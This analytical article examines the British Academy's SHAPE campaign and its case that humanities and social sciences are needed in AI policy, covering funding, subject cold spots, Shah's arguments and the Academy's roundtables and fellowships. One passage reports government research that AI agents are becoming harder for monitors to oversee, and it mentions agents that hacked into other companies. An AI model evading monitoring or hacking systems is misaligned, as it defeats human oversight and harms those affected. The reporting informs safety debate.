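# The British Academy's SHAPE campaign and its case for the humanities and social sciences in AI policy

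## The British Academy and the launch of SHAPE

SHAPE is an umbrella term for the social sciences, the humanities and the arts, coined as a counterpart to STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The acronym is short for "Social Sciences, Humanities and the Arts for People and the Economy". The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, launched the name in June 2020 with the London School of Economics (LSE), Arts Council England and several other bodies. The Academy has since used the name in arguing that technical experts alone cannot govern artificial intelligence well.

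The British Academy is a national academy, a self-governing body of elected scholars that funds research and advises government. It received its Royal Charter in 1902 and has about 1,800 Fellows in Britain and abroad, chosen for their distinction as scholars. It often acts with Britain's three other national academies: the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences.

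The Academy governs itself, but the state pays for most of what it does. According to the British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026), grants made up 92% of its income in the year to March 2026. Of the £62.49 million in grants, £55.74 million came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which at the time also led on AI policy. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the Academy lists government grants of £96.54 million for the year before, out of a total income of £106.15 million. Most of the fall came from a single fund for international research partnerships, which shrank from £33.46 million to £2.85 million. The Academy passes most of its money on to scholars. In 2025–26 it spent £45.79 million on awards, including 456 small research grants and 39 postdoctoral fellowships.

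The Academy depends for its income on the ministers it is trying to persuade, and those ministers change often. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade absorbed DSIT. In Times Higher Education's *Chris McDonald 'will challenge researchers more than Vallance'* (2026), the science policy professor Luke Georghiou counted 18 science ministers since the start of Tony Blair's government.

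### The argument came before the name

In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, then a senior government adviser, advertised on his blog for data scientists, mathematicians and physicists to join him at the centre of government. Hetan Shah, who was about to leave the Royal Statistical Society to become the British Academy's chief executive, replied in a column for the journal *Nature*, which Chimica Oggi-Chemistry Today reprinted as *Global problems need social science* (2020). Shah agreed that data could do a great deal for policy, but it worried him that Cummings had put science and technology ahead of the humanities and social sciences.

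Shah made the case mostly through examples. In the West African Ebola epidemic, anthropologists such as Melissa Leach proposed replacing risky burial rituals with safer ones instead of trying to eliminate them, and Shah gave the anthropologists a good part of the credit for curbing the disease. He called vaccine hesitancy the main cause of the return of measles, and said that anthropologists understand such hesitancy better than vaccine developers do. He gave AI half a sentence, listing the development of ethical frameworks for it alongside the fight against misinformation as problems that better science alone cannot solve. He also warned that policy can fail when officials trust data science without asking which data are missing, or how algorithms make existing biases worse.

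Shah also suggested that governments could use workshops, funding schemes and policy fellowships to bring outside scholars into policymaking, as the Centre for Science and Policy in Cambridge already did. His examples are hand-picked successes, and he offered no case in which a government took social scientists' advice and failed anyway. Still, most of the policy argument the Academy now makes under the SHAPE name was in print five months before the name existed.

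### The launch

The name SHAPE grew out of a different complaint. Julia Black, a law professor, then a senior manager at the LSE and later president of the British Academy, told the story in Futurum Careers' *STEM, STEAM and now SHAPE*. Around the time of Brexit, she and the research heads of other universities had to argue for public funding, and nearly all the examples her colleagues offered came from STEM. She concluded that politicians like "pills and widgets". Social scientists and humanities scholars produce analyses and interpretations that some other scholar always contests, so to outsiders they seem to be squabbling.

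Black invited people from the British Academy, the Academy of Social Sciences and two public research funders, the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), to a breakfast meeting at the LSE. The group then hired a creative agency, which came up with the acronym. In Social Science Space's *SHAPE* (2020), Black argued that STEM subjects are just as varied and have factions of their own, but a shared brand hides this. STEM was also a precedent for the power of a good acronym. Its American promoters had earlier tried the far less catchy "Smet", as The Guardian (2020) recalled in an editorial welcoming SHAPE.

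Accounts differ on who was behind the launch:

- ArtsProfessional, a trade publication for the arts, named Arts Council England and the LSE as leaders of the campaign and the British Academy as a partner.
- The Guardian had the British Academy spearheading a group that included the other two.
- Tes' *'Shape' subjects crucial for meaningful catch-up effort* (2020) credited the British Academy, the Arts Council and the Campaign for Social Science.
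- The University of Edinburgh, on its page *SHAPE (Social Sciences Humanities & the Arts for People and the Economy)*, credited the British Academy and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of the AHRC and ESRC.
- Black (2022), in *Becoming SHAPE*, listed the Arts Council, both research councils, the LSE and some "friends", including the agency Porter Novelli, as the Academy's partners.

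The British Academy is the only body in all five versions. Some of the confusion probably arises because Black worked for the LSE while she was president-elect of the Academy.

A second source of confusion is *Shape the Future*, a separate programme of research and discussion that the Academy began in May 2020 to bring its scholars' ideas to the recovery from Covid. SHAPE, by contrast, is a name and a campaign for the subjects themselves. The British Academy (2020) publicised the programme's workshops on 29 June, within days of the SHAPE launch. Morgan Jones, Abrams and Lahiri (2020) then added to the confusion with the subtitle of their paper *Shape the Future*, which used capitals to describe how the disciplines "can SHAPE" a post-pandemic future.

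Black gave the campaign three aims in November 2020: to explain what the subjects are, to illustrate their value, and to encourage people to study them and make careers with them. By June 2022 she had four aims, which were to inform, illustrate, inspire and include. Throughout, she insisted that SHAPE was STEM's partner, not its rival. She told the Observer, in comments the LSE reproduced in *Professor Julia Black on new scheme* (2020), that people sometimes dismissed the humanities as "soft subjects" and that this mattered for basic education and research funding. This concern had prompted the campaign, and it had some basis. ArtsProfessional noted that until 2019 most major UK universities left creative subjects off their lists of preferred A-levels, and The Guardian quoted a former education secretary, Nicky Morgan, telling pupils that STEM subjects were the ones to keep their options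 open.

According to ArtsProfessional, the campaign's partners hoped to attract more research funding, and they told supporters in an information pack that they might have to supply success stories and ask parliamentarians for support. AI was not among the reasons for the campaign. Black's November 2020 essay mentions it once, as a source of computational methods that social scientists can borrow.

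### From a name to influence

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its activities to produce the result it wants. The chain below is reconstructed from the Academy's documents and actions, and the Academy's staff might well describe it differently.

1. A common name raises the standing of the subjects among pupils, funders and ministers.
2. An argument shows policymakers why they need these subjects for problems that look technical.
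3. Regular contact between scholars and officials carries advice into government.
4. Alliances with scientific and engineering bodies lend that advice weight.

This order is logical, not historical. Shah had made the argument and proposed the fellowships before anyone thought of the acronym, and the Academy had already written a report on data governance with the Royal Society in 2017. Even if the name does nothing for the subjects' standing, the Academy can therefore still make its argument, place its scholars in departments and work with engineers, though from a weaker position.

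A name might help because labels affect status. Sophie Goldsworthy, a director at Oxford University Press, said in the publisher's *Introducing SHAPE* that how we describe a thing can "accord or diminish its power". STEM is the obvious example, though decades of anxiety about skills and competitiveness also helped it.

### Has the name raised the subjects' standing?

Black wrote in 2022 that universities, colleges, museums, journalists and members of Parliament were adopting the name SHAPE, and that Oxford University Press was organising its strategy around it. She gave no count, but some examples support her claim. The University of Edinburgh applied the name to its research on Covid and to joint work with scientists on AI and food security, as described in *Research drive seeks to shape a better society*. The Academy of Social Sciences used the name in the title of a joint report with the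 British Academy, announced in *New report reveals real-world impact of social sciences and humanities research*. The most prominent example is Patrick Vallance, who as science minister spoke of "SHAPE disciplines" at the British Academy's SHAPE Conference in March 2026. However, most of these users already worked in the subjects or sold books about them, and Vallance was a guest at the Academy's own event.

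Use of the acronym is also a poor measure of esteem for the subjects it covers. ArtsProfessional called the launch a "rebranding exercise" and pointed to an earlier attempt, STEAM, which added the arts to STEM and had failed to change how people saw arts degrees. Shah conceded that STEAM "never really took off". He and Black attributed this to its treating the arts as an add-on and leaving out the social sciences and humanities. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that a better acronym will succeed, because acronyms in general may not change people's views. The same ArtsProfessional article that announced the campaign described SHAPE as a counterpart to STEM for "soft subjects". Within a year of the launch, Noakes (2021), a historian at the University of Essex, was protesting against government plans to cut funding for arts degrees.

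The closest thing to an experiment is a pilot in eight schools, which Futurum Careers describes. In workshops, pupils aged 12 to 14 examined trains, masks and shoes through several SHAPE subjects at once. Afterwards, 67% said they were much more or a little more interested in learning about the subjects, and 58% said they were more likely to take them after 16. These are good results for a set of workshops, but they are weak evidence that the name itself had an effect, because the pupils also had several lessons. Answers given just after an enjoyable lesson are also weak evidence of what pupils will choose two or more years later.

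The SHAPE Observatory, the Academy's data service on the health of the disciplines, provides harder evidence. Its best-known product is a set of maps of "cold spots", places where no university within commuting distance teaches a given subject. According to the British Academy's *Mapping SHAPE provision in UK higher education*, analysts draw a circle of 60 kilometres around each institution that teaches the subject, and any area outside every circle is a cold spot. The measure is crude because it ignores transport links, includes parts of South Wales in circles drawn across the water from south-west England, and leaves out distance-only providers such as the Open University. But distance matters to many students. In 2023/24, 56% of UK undergraduates studied close to home, according to the British Academy's *University course closures leave students unable to study many SHAPE subjects* (2025),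 and the number taking modern foreign languages had nearly halved since 2011.

The newer data are worse for some subjects and places. Cullen reports in *Subject cold spots are growing. We need to address the root causes* that the last undergraduate English degree in Cumbria has closed to new entrants, and that Kent and parts of the south coast became cold spots for several subjects within a year. In 2024–25, history enrolments rose 6% in the Russell Group of research universities and fell 5% elsewhere. Mckenzie, Roblero and Cullen (2026) found in *Staff numbers are falling in some cold spot areas* that German and Scandinavian studies had 35% fewer academic staff than in 2012/13, and that the number of first-year students in those subjects in the East Midlands fell from 55 to none. Smith (2026) described the cold spots in *A statement from the President of the British Academy* as "not only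 persisting but worsening".

This evidence does not prove that the name has failed. Total SHAPE enrolments were up 7% on 2011–12, and Times Higher Education's *Humanities enrolments teeter, loan data reveals* (2026) reported history and the social sciences edging up while languages and the creative arts kept falling. The Academy blames university finances and a funding system that makes institutions compete for students. On that account, a university short of money can close even a well-respected subject. Demand may also change for reasons unconnected with the campaign. Times Higher Education's *Will Powell's school curriculum changes shake-up HE pipeline?* (2026) raised the possibility that a more creative and vocational school curriculum could revive interest in arts degrees.

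The figures show a drawback of grouping the subjects together. SHAPE covers business, law and psychology as well as German and classics, so a healthy total can hide a collapse in languages. The Observatory is useful because it breaks the total down by subject, and this seems to have influenced officials more than the acronym has. Cullen notes that the government recognised the effects of cold spots in England in its white paper on post-16 education and set up a group to look for solutions, while Welsh ministers ordered a review of regional subject provision.

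Nobody seems to have tested the standing of the SHAPE subjects directly, by comparing what ministers and officials thought of them before and after 2020, but the change of science minister in 2026 gives a rough idea. Vallance's successor, Chris McDonald, is a chemical engineer whose brief includes both the AHRC and the ESRC. Times Higher Education's *Science minister* (2026) reported that McDonald told vice-chancellors in September that he would make the case for science, and that a minister in the culture department would "consider the arts". He added that there was no "binary choice" between the arts and humanities and STEM, but he complained that too few scientists and engineers are present where key decisions are made, which is close to what Cummings thought in 2020. The next day, Times Higher Education's *Chris McDonald's 'unrelenting' science focus raises concerns* (2026) reported alarm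 among senior arts and humanities figures.

One speech is weak evidence, but the difference a single reshuffle made suggests that six years of the SHAPE name have not secured the subjects' place in Whitehall. The Academy also seems to think their place is unsettled, since its submission for the *Autumn budget 2026* (2026) still asked the government to recognise what SHAPE disciplines contribute to national priorities.

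## Why the Academy says AI policy needs the humanities and social sciences

Six years after his column for *Nature*, Hetan Shah wrote a whole article about AI in the newsletter of the research funder UKRI. In *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences*, Shah (2026) argued that AI may not deliver the promised prosperity, health and security unless researchers work on the human questions alongside the technical ones.

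Shah's short article runs several arguments together. This section separates them and adds one from an earlier Academy note and one from another of Shah's articles, making six in all. Shah doesn't number the arguments, so this division is a reconstruction. It is useful because the arguments rest on different evidence and call for different disciplines, and some are much better than others.

### Systems that work and still fail

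The Academy's most basic argument is that a system can do what its designers specified and still fail once people have to live with it. Engineers can check a system against its specification, but they have no special knowledge of how the people affected will react, so governments need other experts too. The British Academy (2022) argued this in a note on a roundtable with the government's Office for AI, using the example of the algorithm that set exam grades in England in 2020.

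The education secretary cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of Covid. Ofqual, the exam regulator, explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that each student was to get the grade they would most likely have achieved. Schools submitted a grade for every student and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual's model then estimated each school's spread of grades, mainly from its past results, and assigned those grades to students in rank order. After a public outcry, students received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

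In a footnote to its 2022 note, the Academy called the algorithm "highly effective". The Academy wrote that the algorithm had met its specifications and made good decisions with the data it had, and that the failure lay in ignoring the context and the likely reaction. It added that examiners use elaborate algorithms to adjust and standardise marks every year without a similar revolt.

This is too generous to the model. Ofqual measured its accuracy on data from 2019, when students had sat real exams. But the data contained no teachers' rankings. Cambridge Assessment's *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades* explains that Ofqual assumed teachers would have ranked students in the exact order of their results. The test therefore showed how well the model predicted a school's spread of grades, but ignored the mistakes teachers make in ranking. The model was probably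 less accurate for individual students in 2020 than the test implied. A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could also come first in the ranking and still miss the top grade, because the model had allocated none to the school.

Ofqual also had to answer whether the model treated poorer students worse. It replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments to schools' grades were similar in size across socio-economic groups. They were larger for better-off students at A and A*, and for poorer students at lower grades. This is relevant to the charge of class bias, but it doesn't help a student whose own grade was wrong.

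The exam algorithm is a poor example of a sound system that met a hostile public. If the model was technically weak, closer scrutiny by outside statisticians might have prevented part of the fiasco, and the case is also an argument for more technical expertise. It still supports a narrower argument for the humanities and social sciences, because someone had to decide whether fair grades are ones that look right for each school or ones that each student has earned, and no measure of accuracy can settle that. A lawyer or a philosopher might have raised the question early. They might also have guessed that students who put up with standardised marks in a normal year would reject them when they had not sat the exam.

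### Public acceptance

Shah's next premise is that a technology needs a "social licence", meaning public acceptance beyond legal permission. He gives two British examples. The first is the public backlash against genetically modified food in the 1990s. The second is care.data, a later project to take patient records from GP practices and link them with hospital data. Shah says it failed because its promoters thought it so obviously good that they could push it through without engaging the public. He concludes that skipping public engagement loses more than it saves, and that the humanities and social sciences can find out how people want a technology to develop. Care.data also illustrates the previous argument better than the exam algorithm does, because Shah's criticism of the project doesn't depend on how well anyone could link the records.

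Shah argues that AI's licence is in doubt, citing an April 2026 Opinium poll of 2,000 UK adults described in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). In the poll, 41% said they were afraid of AI. Only 24% thought it positive for humanity, and 39% disagreed. Even so, 43% expected to use AI in the future, while 26% did not.

Elena Simperl and Bobby Duffy, two of the professors behind the poll, interpreted it differently. Simperl said that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better. Duffy thought the public's instinct was to move more carefully. His reading fits the answers on regulation better, since 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

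Public disapproval can stop a technology only if people are able to refuse it. Shoppers can leave genetically modified food on the shelf, but workers usually cannot refuse AI that their employer brings in, so unpopular systems may spread anyway. The social licence argument is therefore strongest where AI depends on the public's cooperation, for instance when developers need patient records or a site for a data centre. Shah mentions the growing backlash against data centres in the United States and elsewhere.

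Shah argues that AI has to deserve people's trust, so publicity urging them to trust it is not enough. The argument draws on a distinction made by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, a former president of the Academy, between trust, which is an attitude people hold, and trustworthiness, which is a quality of the technology and the systems around it. For Shah, deserving trust means good governance and clear rules on who is liable.

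O'Neill's distinction also limits what the poll can prove. Pollsters measure trust, and people's trust in a system may not match how safe it is. Shah doesn't say whether the public was right about genetically modified food. If it was wrong, following public opinion had a drawback that he leaves out.

The importance of the public's views doesn't show that governments need humanities scholars, because a polling firm or a competent civil servant can consult the public too. O'Neill gives the minister a reason to work on liability law instead of an advertising campaign, which is a more specific contribution than Shah's promise of "deep insight from the public".

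### Adoption and the claim about capability

Shah takes from the historian David Edgerton the idea that people overestimate the importance of invention and underestimate that of adoption. An organisation that buys an AI system still has to change its workflow, train its staff and deal with its old computer systems, all of which social scientists study. Shah then makes a much stronger claim, that AI's hardest problems are "no longer about capability but about deployment, institutions and legitimacy".

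The King's College London survey gives this mixed support. Of the 506 employers surveyed, all with at least 11 staff, 92% already used AI somewhere in the organisation. Such firms evidently have little difficulty starting to use AI, but they may have difficulty getting much out of it. Only 46% of workers used it at least a few times a month, and 47% of the workers who used it said it had made no real difference to how well they did their jobs. By contrast, 86% of employers reported productivity gains, though half of those called the gains modest. A sociologist of work could usefully study this gap between managers and staff. However, employers most often named concern about errors and bias as an obstacle to wider use (35%), ahead of cost (30%) and lack of skills (25%), and errors are at least partly a fault in the technology.

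More serious evidence against Shah's claim comes from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems. Companies increasingly use such systems as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one incident during the institute's own testing. A common safeguard is a monitor, often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can block a harmful step. This works only while the actions and reasoning reveal misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

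Controlling AI agents is an unsolved technical problem, and Shah's contrast leaves no room for it. It arguably isn't a problem of capability, since the agents are, if anything, too capable, and it isn't mainly one of deployment, institutions or legitimacy. The omission is odd because Shah mentions AI agents that hacked into other companies near the start of his article. He treats these incidents as a cause of public concern and doesn't discuss the engineering behind them.

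His claim may hold for much everyday office software, but it is wrong about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. His argument also doesn't depend on it. Even if engineers solved the control problem, lawyers and political scientists would still have plenty of work helping to decide who may release a powerful agent, on what evidence, and who pays when it does harm.

### Old questions

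Shah describes many of the questions AI raises as "old questions in new clothing", such as how labour markets absorb technological change, how to govern institutions that make decisions about people, and what language does and doesn't encode. Scholars in philosophy, history, economics, linguistics and law have worked on such questions for centuries, so policymakers should use what they have learned.

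The British Academy's 2022 note gives an example from law of how existing knowledge can inform new AI rules. In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, on the principle that a person or an institution made it. Citizens usually have a right to a hearing about decisions that affect them. If an AI system generates the decision and nobody can explain how, it becomes hard to hold anyone accountable. Lawyers at the roundtable warned that a regulatory strategy that ignores this opacity could be challenged in court, and some participants wanted the law to require a human role in AI decisions.

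Experience can also mislead. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices test a system exhaustively and then freeze it. The roundtable's participants thought this practice would work rather badly for AI systems that keep learning. Anyone who says that AI raises an old question therefore has to show that the new case resembles the old one in the respect that matters. Shah's list of questions is only a start on this.

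Literary studies offer a less obvious example. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2025) makes eight claims, the first being that "models make words, but people make meaning". A language model predicts sequences of words, and its output can be fluent but false. In 1967 Roland Barthes proposed that a text's meaning comes from the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention. Klein and colleagues use this idea to argue that a chatbot seems to know things because readers expect intention and care behind language, and supply both themselves when no one is there. If they are right, a regulator assessing a medical chatbot should test how patients interpret its answers as well as whether the answers are accurate.

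Klein and colleagues also make claims that are closer to current policy disputes. They argue that openness is not an easy fix, that limited access to computing power lets companies capture the field, and that generative AI can never be representative. If the last claim is correct, developers cannot cure bias just by adding data from groups they had neglected. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that humanities research very rarely ends in a simple conclusion and usually aims for a deeper understanding of a big question, which may frustrate officials who have to draft a bill.

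Klein and colleagues also raise a problem with calls to include "the humanities". They cite a review of papers from FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The review classed 11% of the papers as philosophy, and no other humanities subject was prominent enough to get its own category. Klein and colleagues suspect that scientists like philosophy because it can abstract away from messy human beings. A department that invites one philosopher could therefore think it has included the humanities without ever hearing from a historian or a linguist.

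### Who gains

Shah also draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and Fellow of the Academy, who argues that technology does not automatically have progressive effects. Researchers should therefore ask in whose interests companies develop AI, and how to govern it so that it benefits "the many, not the few".

Shah returns to the King's poll for evidence. Around six in ten people thought AI's economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought society would share them fairly. These are expectations and could be wrong. The survey of employers is somewhat more informative about what has already happened, with 22% saying they had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI, and 29% among large organisations. Workers' and employers' interests also conflict over the gains. While 58% of workers wanted them to go towards higher pay,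 36% of employers thought companies should be free to keep them.

Acemoglu's premise is hard to dispute, but it supports the case for the SHAPE disciplines as a group less than Shah suggests. It is mainly a reason to involve economists, whom the government already employs in large numbers. Research also cannot settle the question alone. For example, 53% of the public supported taxing companies that replace workers with AI and using the money for retraining. Economists can estimate how such a tax would affect wages and investment, but whether to levy it is a political choice.

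### Humanities skills in the job market

The sixth argument is about jobs. Shah writes in *We need humanities more than ever in the age of AI* that AI is quickly getting better at well-defined problems with plenty of data, so it is "plausible" that employers will pay a higher premium for skills the humanities offer, such as critical and creative thinking. He quotes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks studying the humanities will matter "more than ever". If so, universities are cutting these subjects at the wrong time. The Academy's analysis shows that the number of early-career humanities academics has fallen by 20% in a decade.

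When machines make one kind of work cheap, the skills that complement it become more valuable, provided that the machines can't supply those skills too. The reasoning is sound, but that condition looks doubtful. In *AI and the future of the humanities*, Oliver (2026), a literary critic, describes spending about 45 minutes asking two AI models, Claude and GPT-6 Astra, whether eighteenth-century moralists other than Adam Smith made much use of the phrase "self-command". The question was neither well defined nor a matter of crunching data, yet Oliver came away thinking that AI would soon undercut historical scholarship "quite severely".

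Evidence from employers is limited and mixed. Times Higher Education's *The AI era is exactly the wrong time* mentions a single finance firm that has shifted its hiring from STEM graduates towards humanities students. In the King's survey, two-thirds of employers thought young people should put vocational and technical careers ahead of university as protection against AI.

In *The Humanities Paradox in AI*, a blog post for the North American Conference on British Studies, the historian Chloe Northrop describes looking at Anthropic's careers page after Amodei's remark went viral. Northrop found dozens of openings for engineers and machine learning researchers but none that explicitly asked for training in the humanities. Northrop objects that the curiosity and good communication Amodei had praised are not the same as expertise. Historians are trained to interpret incomplete and conflicting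 evidence and to trace the consequences of institutional decisions. Northrop concedes that few humanities PhDs apply to AI companies and that many lack the technical fluency to work with engineers, but replies that people don't prepare for jobs that don't exist. Northrop's main example of how this could be different is the philosopher Amanda Askell, who works on the values and behaviour of Anthropic's models.

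Northrop's distinction exposes a tension in the Academy's case. Shah's article on skills presents the humanities as a general training in thinking, but his arguments about policy depend on specialist knowledge. A government that only wants critical thinkers can hire any bright graduate, so it needs the Academy's scholars only if they know things that other clever people don't.

### Self-interest, vagueness and practice

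Shah's conclusions suit his employer, since the Academy exists to promote the disciplines he wants governments to consult. He ends his UKRI article by asking other funders of AI to reserve money for "the human questions". He may still be right, and engineers' organisations argue for engineering in much the same way, but his interest is a good reason to check how he chooses his examples. His 2020 column had only successes, while his 2026 article has cases in which officials and companies ignored the public and suffered for it. He mentions no project that succeeded without consulting anyone, so readers cannot tell how much difference consultation would have made.

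A second complaint is that a minister told to "include more disciplines" still doesn't know what to decide differently. In the University of Birmingham's *The social science agenda for the AI revolution*, Slava Jankin, who directs the university's Centre for AI in Government, tries to be more specific by naming two methods that could improve AI systems themselves. Causal inference helps researchers work out what an intervention changes, whereas machine learning by itself finds only correlations. Ethnography, the close study of how people live and work, can correct designers' naive assumptions about their users. These are useful answers, but statisticians and epidemiologists also practise causal inference, so a government could get that benefit without SHAPE scholars.

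The 2022 roundtable also produced advice a minister could act on. Participants widely agreed that regulating AI purely sector by sector would miss disadvantages that build up for the same people across several sectors. The British Academy presented the discussion as evidence of what SHAPE disciplines offer, but the guests included AI experts from the other national academies and professional bodies, and the note does not record who made which point.

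Involving social scientists in AI projects does not guarantee responsible practice. In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, a report for the Innovation Research Caucus, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects that involved AI. They found growing attention to privacy, transparency, fairness and ethics, but these concerns were "unevenly embedded" across the projects. They propose that UKRI evaluate responsible AI throughout the life of a project.

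The Academy could fairly reply that most of these researchers were probably using AI as a tool, and that someone who uses machine learning to analyse survey data need not be an expert on its governance. The sample also included only social science projects, so it doesn't show whether engineers do any better. Even so, the study undermines the assumption that a wider mix of disciplines is itself a safeguard. A department that brings in a social scientist still has to check what that person knows about the decision being made.

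## How the Academy tries to influence government

The Academy tries to reach officials who work on AI mainly by inviting them to roundtables, placing researchers in their departments, running a policy programme on digital society and sending written submissions to ministers. Officials' participation is much easier to show than any effect on their decisions.

### Private roundtables

The British Academy held an online roundtable with the Office for AI in February 2022, while officials there were preparing a white paper on how Britain should regulate AI. The Academy sent the guests nine questions in advance, including one about their top priority for the white paper.

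The main advice was to combine rules for each sector with rules that apply across all of them. A sector regulator can adapt its rules to the way hospitals or broadcasters use AI. But AI products in very different sectors rely on the same cloud services, data and pre-trained models, and participants feared that a few companies such as Google and Amazon would dominate these. A health regulator can do little about that, so participants wanted the Competition and Markets Authority to stop the big companies locking out smaller ones. They also suggested some universal principles to correct imbalances of information and power between citizens and the people who make decisions about them.

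Participants agreed that good regulation gives companies a licence to innovate. Airlines can carry passengers, for example, because regulators have made sure their aircraft are safe. This is a shrewd argument to put to ministers who want growth, but it doesn't help them decide how strict the rules should be. The Academy's note on the meeting also includes a warning that having stricter rules than other countries could put Britain at an economic disadvantage.

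Everyone wanted to keep a role for humans in AI decisions. They cited the GDPR, the European data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit, as a good if ambiguous example of a law that requires this. They also thought developers should decide at the design stage who is ultimately responsible for a system, so that someone is accountable when a driverless car or a cancer diagnosis goes wrong.

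The government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in March 2023, proposed five principles for every sector, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply them in their own fields, at first without any new law. This is close to the roundtable's combination of sector rules and common principles, and the title echoes the idea of a licence to innovate. The government did much less on human responsibility. It did not make a human role compulsory, and it postponed decisions about legal liability. Parliament later moved in the opposite direction by relaxing the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

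The similarities are poor evidence that the roundtable influenced the government, which had already listed cross-sector principles as an option and promised a "pro-innovation" system in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, five months before the meeting. The roundtable may have made officials more confident in a plan they already favoured, or it may have made no difference. Only drafts from before and after the meeting could show which.

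The Academy held a similar meeting in November 2024 with Skills England, a new public body that assesses which skills the country needs. According to the British Academy (2025), participants recalled that planners in the early 1970s assumed Yorkshire would need coal miners for a long time, and then demand suddenly fell. More recently, schools had encouraged children to learn to code, which AI can now do. Participants concluded that skills forecasts deserve little trust and that it is safer to focus on general skills and lifelong learning. They thought an "AI GCSE" was unlikely to be useful and preferred teaching AI skills across many subjects.

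This is a better example of learning from old questions than most in Shah's article, because the history led to advice that an official could accept or reject. Participants were less reliable on AI itself. According to the summary, most organisations lacked the computing power to use the most advanced generative models, and the most common uses in the near future would be basic tasks such as spotting potholes. But an organisation can use an advanced model without its own computing power by buying access over the internet. As for results, the summary ends with a promise that Skills England will keep talking to people in the field.

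### Placing researchers in government

Shah recommended policy fellowships in his 2020 column for *Nature*. The Academy's version, the policy-led Innovation Fellowship, places an early- or mid-career researcher with a government department or regulator for 12 months. According to the British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2024-25, Route B*, departments need timely evidence, which outside researchers find hard to supply.

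The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* (2025) lists seven awards on digital society, worth about £640,000 in total. DSIT and the AHRC funded the awards, with the AHRC contributing through Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on responsible AI. Two fellows went to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), where the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together.

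| Researcher | Host | Topic | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophie Frost, University for the Creative Arts | Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) | Digital innovation and regional growth | £64,102 |
| Richard Osborne, Glasgow | DCMS | AI, intellectual property and the creative industries | £88,821 |
| Natalie Leesakul, Nottingham | DSIT, AI Policy Directorate | How regulation affects the adoption of AI | £106,704 |
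| Jack Stilgoe, University College London | DSIT, AISI | The government's approach to AI safety | £93,866 |
| Stergios Aidinlis, Durham | DRCF | AI regulation and auditing | £72,495 |
| Yiquan Gu, Reading | DRCF | AI regulation and auditing | £119,718 |
| Pieter Verdegem, Westminster | Ofcom, the communications regulator | AI and public trust in information | £94,286 |

Two further fellows worked on AI skills with Skills England, then part of the Department for Education. The British Academy's *Two Innovation Fellowships awarded to support research into AI Skills* (2025) lists awards of £120,000 to Nisreen Ameen, to study inequalities in AI skills between regions and social groups, and £60,607 to Denis Newman-Griffis, to collect data on current skills and training needs. Participants in the Skills England roundtable put together a reading list that includes work by both, so the Academy's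 events and fellowships evidently draw on some of the same people. This helps officials build lasting relationships with scholars, but it also means they hear from fewer people than the number of activities suggests.

The hosts help design the topics, which the Academy says should fit their policy and regulatory priorities. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2026-27, Route B Policy-led Scheme Guidance Notes* set stricter conditions for the next round than academics are used to. The host must agree to everything a fellow produces and clear academic papers before the fellow writes them up. The Academy does not guarantee that fellows can publish anything. Fellows must also accept the host's standards of behaviour, including the Civil Service code where it applies, and may lose the fellowship if they break them.

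In return, fellows get access that few academics have. They may brief ministers, and they can work on a question before the department has settled it. But their position makes it hard to argue that the department is asking the wrong question, which is often the most useful thing a humanities scholar could say. Leesakul's brief, for example, includes harms such as discrimination, but its central question is how regulation affects the adoption of AI by businesses and consumers, which a fellow could answer well without asking where adoption is a bad idea.

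### What came of the fellowship at AISI

Stilgoe's fellowship is a good test of this problem because he has criticised the field in which AISI works. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, analysed survey responses from 4,260 AI researchers. When asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. The paper concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

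The data don't fully support that conclusion. Asking people about their greatest worry doesn't show how seriously they take the others, and O'Donovan and his colleagues counted worries about alignment and control (4%) separately from existential risk. The answers also date from June and July 2024, well before AISI published its evidence that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor. Fewer than one in twenty of the researchers invited are in the data. Still, the conclusion directly challenges the priorities of AI safety research, and AISI would benefit from hearing it.

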